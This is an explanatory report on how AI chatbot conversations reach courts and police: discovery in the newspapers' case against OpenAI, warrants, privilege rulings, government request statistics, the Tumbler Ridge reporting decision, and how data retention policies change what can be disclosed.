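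In July the newspapers asked the court to punish OpenAI. They accused it of deleting ChatGPT logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search for their content, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. They said an OpenAI employee's testimony contradicted the company's earlier claims. In AsiaOne's *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson called the allegations "blatantly false" and said the newspapers were trying to invade the privacy of people with no part in the case.

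If OpenAI did have such tools, its users may have lost privacy unnecessarily, because the parties could have searched for the relevant conversations from the start. If it didn't, the newspapers are attacking OpenAI for limits it described honestly. Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that in early November the court still had to decide whether OpenAI's training was fair use.

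Once a lawsuit is likely, an American company has to keep relevant evidence, and routine deletion can look like destroying it. A company that wants to keep fewer logs faces much less legal risk if it adopts a short retention period before anyone sues and applies it to everyone.

### The first known warrant

Police usually want one person's conversations. Homeland Security investigators obtained the first known federal warrant for ChatGPT user data in 2025, Forbes reported that October. An undercover agent had been exchanging messages with a suspected administrator of child abuse websites, who mentioned using ChatGPT and shared some of the results. The suspect had asked it what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met a character from *Star Trek*, and in another exchange had received a comic poem in the style of Donald Trump.

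In the warrant, investigators asked OpenAI to find the account behind those prompts and hand over its other conversations, along with names and payment details. OpenAI supplied some data, but the investigators had apparently already identified their suspect from what he had told the agent about his life.

OpenAI could match the prompts to an account only because it stored ordinary conversations, since no misuse classifier would have flagged a comic poem. The request resembled the "reverse-prompt warrant" that Christakis warns about, but was narrower because the agent knew that a particular suspect had used these prompts.

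### Chats as evidence in lawsuits and trials

In August 2026, The Washington Post found chatbot conversations in 12 public court cases from the previous two years. TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026) notes that much of the evidence in investigations and lawsuits never becomes public, so the true number is probably higher.

A teenager identified in court records as R.K.C. sued Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube, alleging that their platforms had contributed to addiction and mental health problems. The companies' lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history. In one message, he asked the chatbot to explain his father's remark about a possible million-dollar settlement. A defence lawyer could use the message to suggest that the family only wanted money, though it reads more like a puzzled teenager asking for help.

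R.K.C. settled with three of the companies and dropped the case against Meta. The lawyer Mike Morgan said the ChatGPT messages did not affect the outcome. But he warned that a 15-year-old may tell a chatbot things he wouldn't tell a parent or therapist, without realising that they could end up in a defence expert's report.

Courts have also begun to decide whether a person can keep such chats out of evidence. In *United States v. Heppner* (February 2026), a financier facing fraud charges had used Claude to work through possible defences, without instruction from his lawyers, and then sent them the results. The FBI found the documents when it searched his home, and Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that prosecutors could use them.

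American law protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer that are made to get or give legal advice. Rakoff found that Heppner's chats didn't qualify because Claude isn't a lawyer, and because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to collect the conversations and disclose them to others, including government authorities. Sending them to a lawyer afterwards didn't make them privileged. A separate rule protects material that people prepare for a lawsuit, but Rakoff held that it didn't apply here because the lawyers had not asked for the work. He left open whether the answer would change if they had.

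The same month, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan took a different view in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, where a woman representing herself had used ChatGPT to prepare her case. The judge treated ChatGPT as a tool and protected the material as her preparation for the lawsuit. The rulings don't directly conflict, because a person without a lawyer has to do the lawyer's work. But the judges disagree about whether typing something into a chatbot is like telling another person. On Rakoff's view, a company that reserves broader rights to read and disclose conversations also weakens its users' claim to confidentiality in court.

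### How many requests governments make

OpenAI and Anthropic publish counts of government requests. Governments normally need a search warrant to obtain conversations, while a subpoena can be enough for account details such as a name or payment record. Emergency requests concern a danger of death or serious injury.

| Company and period | Type of request | Received | Led to disclosure | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
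| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | Account details | 224 | 146 | 65% |
| | Conversations | 75 | 62 | 83% |
| | Emergency | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | Account details | 620 | Not in the headline figures | |
| | Conversations | 146 | Not in the headline figures | |
| | Emergency | 28 | Not in the headline figures | |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | Account details | 20 | 7 | 35% |
| | Conversations | 2 | 2 | 100% |
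| | Emergency | 0 | 0 | |
| | Preserve data | 7 | Not applicable | |

Requests for conversations are few but rising fast. OpenAI received 13 in the second half of 2024, and its *Trust & transparency* reports 146 for the first half of 2026. TechSpot's figure of more than 80 accounts for late 2025 counts only those whose conversations OpenAI disclosed. The total is 392 accounts when those whose account details were disclosed and the one emergency case are included, assuming no account appears twice.

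ChatGPT has 800 million weekly users, so 84 accounts is about one user in 9.5 million. Most people are therefore very unlikely to have their chats handed to the police this way. A single order in the Times case covered far more conversations than all these warrants combined, though without names.

The table leaves out national security requests, which American companies may report only in broad ranges. OpenAI's range for late 2025 was 0 to 249. The table also leaves out civil subpoenas. OpenAI (2026) says it will notify users before it discloses data in a civil case, where legally possible and appropriate. Searches of people's own phones and laptops are missing too, because they do not go through the company.

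Companies also send information to the authorities without being asked. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI made 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child sexual exploitation, about 160 times the number of government requests it received. Federal law requires these reports but doesn't require companies to report people who threaten violence, and OpenAI hasn't said how often it reports them.

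### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people, most of them at a secondary school, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then died by suicide. Later that month The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had found the attacker's account in June 2025. The attacker had described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days, and an automated system had flagged the conversations. About a dozen employees discussed them, and some wanted to tell the police.

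OpenAI banned the account but didn't contact the Canadian police until after the shooting. The company said afterwards that the conversations had not met its standard for reporting at the time, which required a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. It also argued that reporting too readily can harm people's privacy and distress young users and their families when police arrive unannounced.

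The Canadian government summoned OpenAI's staff to Ottawa. Within weeks of the attack, the company announced that it had made its reporting criteria more flexible, so that staff could report a user who had not stated a target, a method and a time. Experts in mental health and behaviour would help with difficult cases, and Canadian police would have a direct contact at the company. OpenAI said it would have reported the account under the new rules. In April its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

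The system detected the warning signs eight months before the attack, and people read them. The weak point in that account's case was the decision that followed, which keeping more logs or searching them more thoroughly would not have changed.

However, OpenAI failed to detect a second account that the attacker opened after the ban, and found it only after police released the attacker's name. Payment or connection details might have exposed the account without anyone reading more conversations.

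It is also uncertain whether a report would have stopped the attack. Police had already visited the attacker's home over mental health concerns and once removed guns that they later returned. A report might have led them to look again, or they might have filed it without acting.

Reporting everyone who writes about violence would cause its own harm. Suppose OpenAI bans 5,000 accounts a year for violent conversations, and five of those users would go on to attack somebody. Referring all of them would send police 999 harmless people, including novelists and angry teenagers, for every attacker. The staff who read the conversations can pick out dangerous users more accurately than that, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how much more accurately. The company could publish how many cases its staff consider for referral, how many they refer and how often the police find a real danger.

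In a later case, a referral worked. Darren Zhou, a ChatGPT user in Florida, repeatedly described plans to harm an ex-girlfriend, and OpenAI told the FBI. Local police identified the woman and found that Zhou had been sending her anonymous messages. They arrested him in May 2026, and he pleaded guilty and received eight years of probation. The decision to refer him was much easier than the one about Tumbler Ridge because he had a particular victim in mind. The police also checked the threat against evidence from outside the chat before they acted.

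### A privilege for AI conversations

In June 2025, soon after the preservation order, Altman proposed an "AI privilege" that would give conversations with an AI the same kind of protection as conversations with a doctor or a lawyer. He has said that people, especially young people, already use ChatGPT as a therapist. A privilege would generally stop a court from forcing anyone to disclose the protected conversations, however relevant they were.

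The best precedent is *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), in which the US Supreme Court protected a police officer's sessions with a social worker. The Court reasoned that therapy depends on trust, and that without a privilege, patients would say less and much of the evidence courts hoped to obtain would never exist. It also refused to let judges weigh each case separately, because a patient who can't predict whether a conversation will stay private can't rely on the protection.

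Part of this reasoning applies to chatbots, since R.K.C. might never have typed that question if he had known who would read it. The part about lost evidence applies less well because many people already confide in chatbots without any privilege, so a new privilege would remove evidence that courts can now obtain.

Critics also point out that doctors and lawyers accept duties of confidentiality and loyalty in return for privilege, and can lose their licence for breaking them. AI companies have no such duties. Lawmakers could make an AI privilege depend on similar duties, but that is a larger reform than the one Altman described.

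OpenAI would also benefit from the privilege. It proposed it while resisting the newspapers' demand for logs, and a broad privilege would have helped it resist. People who say that a chatbot harmed them also need logs. If the privilege belonged to the user, as it does for patients, those people could waive it and use their own conversations. They would still struggle to prove that the chatbot had treated thousands of others the same way.

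The scope of a legal privilege for AI conversations would be hard to define. A single conversation may move from a recipe to a tax return to a suicide attempt, and somebody would have to decide which parts deserve protection, which might require reading them. The privilege would also need exceptions for people who use a chatbot to plan a crime, as attorney-client privilege has for clients who use a lawyer that way.

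A privilege is also hard to reconcile with log analysis, because the law usually protects a conversation only if the people in it keep it confidential. In *Heppner*, the company's right to collect and disclose chats counted against the defendant. Lawmakers could say that automated safety checks don't end the privilege, but the same exception would be harder to justify for contractors who read chats to improve a product. Companies that want the privilege may have to accept strict limits on who reads their logs.

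A more modest law could require police to get a warrant before obtaining any conversation, and forbid civil litigants from obtaining strangers' chats in bulk unless a targeted search had failed. It would have protected nearly all the users in the Times sample, and the police could still have investigated the suspect who ran child abuse websites. It would not have helped R.K.C., whose own lawsuit had made his mental health an issue.

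### What deletion would have prevented

These disclosures might have been different if companies had screened messages live and stored no conversations, or had kept conversations for seven days, whether for safety or so that users could return to them.

| Disclosure | Live classifier and no stored conversations | Seven-day retention |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million conversations for the newspapers | Prevented | Limited to the latest week, plus anything a court had ordered the company to keep |
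| Deleted chats under the 2025 preservation order | Prevented, unless the court ordered new logging | Not prevented |
| The first known warrant | OpenAI could not have matched the prompts to an account | Prevented if police took longer than a week |
| R.K.C.'s chat history | Prevented, unless he had saved a copy | Probably prevented, unless he had saved a copy |
| Heppner's documents | Not prevented, since the FBI found them in his home | Not prevented |
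| Zhou's threats | Not prevented, since a company can report a flagged message at once | Not prevented |

Limits on safety logs alone would have prevented much less of the disclosure, because most of the 20 million conversations came from the history that ChatGPT saves for its users anyway. To prevent that disclosure, OpenAI would have had to delete the history or encrypt it with keys it didn't hold.

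A service can't hand over logs it doesn't keep. Proton VPN, which hides its customers' internet addresses, has received 458 binding orders since 2017. According to CyberInsider's *Proton says it rejected all 47 data requests targeting VPN users*, it disclosed no user information in response because it didn't have the logs that the authorities wanted. Outside auditors have confirmed that it keeps no such logs. The comparison with AI chat services is imperfect because many people want to reread their chats, while few want to look back at their old VPN traffic.

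A preservation order weakens any promise to delete. Suppose one company keeps chats for seven days and another for 30, and a court orders both to stop deleting for 136 days, the length of OpenAI's order. By the end, the first company has 143 days of chats and the second has 166. Short retention still protects chats deleted before the order, but it does little for people who write while the order is in force, and they may not hear about it until later.

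US law also lets police and other government agencies ask a company to preserve an account's data for 90 days while they seek a warrant. This can keep a conversation that was due to be deleted the next day. Anthropic received seven such requests in late 2025, covering 29 accounts.

A court might order even a company that stores no conversations to start saving them. In *Columbia Pictures v. Bunnell* (2007), a federal court in California ordered TorrentSpy, a search site for shared files, to start saving visitor data that had existed only briefly in its servers' working memory. A live classifier also has to hold each message in memory while it scores it, so a litigant could try the same argument against an AI company. However, saving every conversation would be much more burdensome than saving TorrentSpy's visitor data, and Wang's order did not cover zero data retention (ZDR) customers. Even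 so, a company shouldn't promise that no court could ever make it keep conversations, though it can truthfully say that it doesn't keep them now.

Customer-held storage changes who receives the demand. If a bank keeps its own Claude logs, investigators have to request them from the bank, and Anthropic already prefers that they do. This helps the bank because it learns about the demand, can object, and can identify privileged documents that an AI company may not recognise. The bank also has its own duty to keep evidence once it expects a lawsuit.

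Storing conversation logs with each business customer instead of the AI company also makes bulk requests much harder. A newspaper that wanted a sample of conversations from 2,000 businesses would have to subpoena each business and argue with its lawyers. The AI company could hand over only what it held, such as account details and the category and severity of past alerts. If the company stored encrypted text and only the customer had the key, a court could order the company to produce the files, but nobody could read them without getting the key from the customer.

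The bank's employees gain less. If one of them is getting divorced and the spouse's lawyers demand the logs, the bank decides whether to resist, and it may have no interest in doing so.
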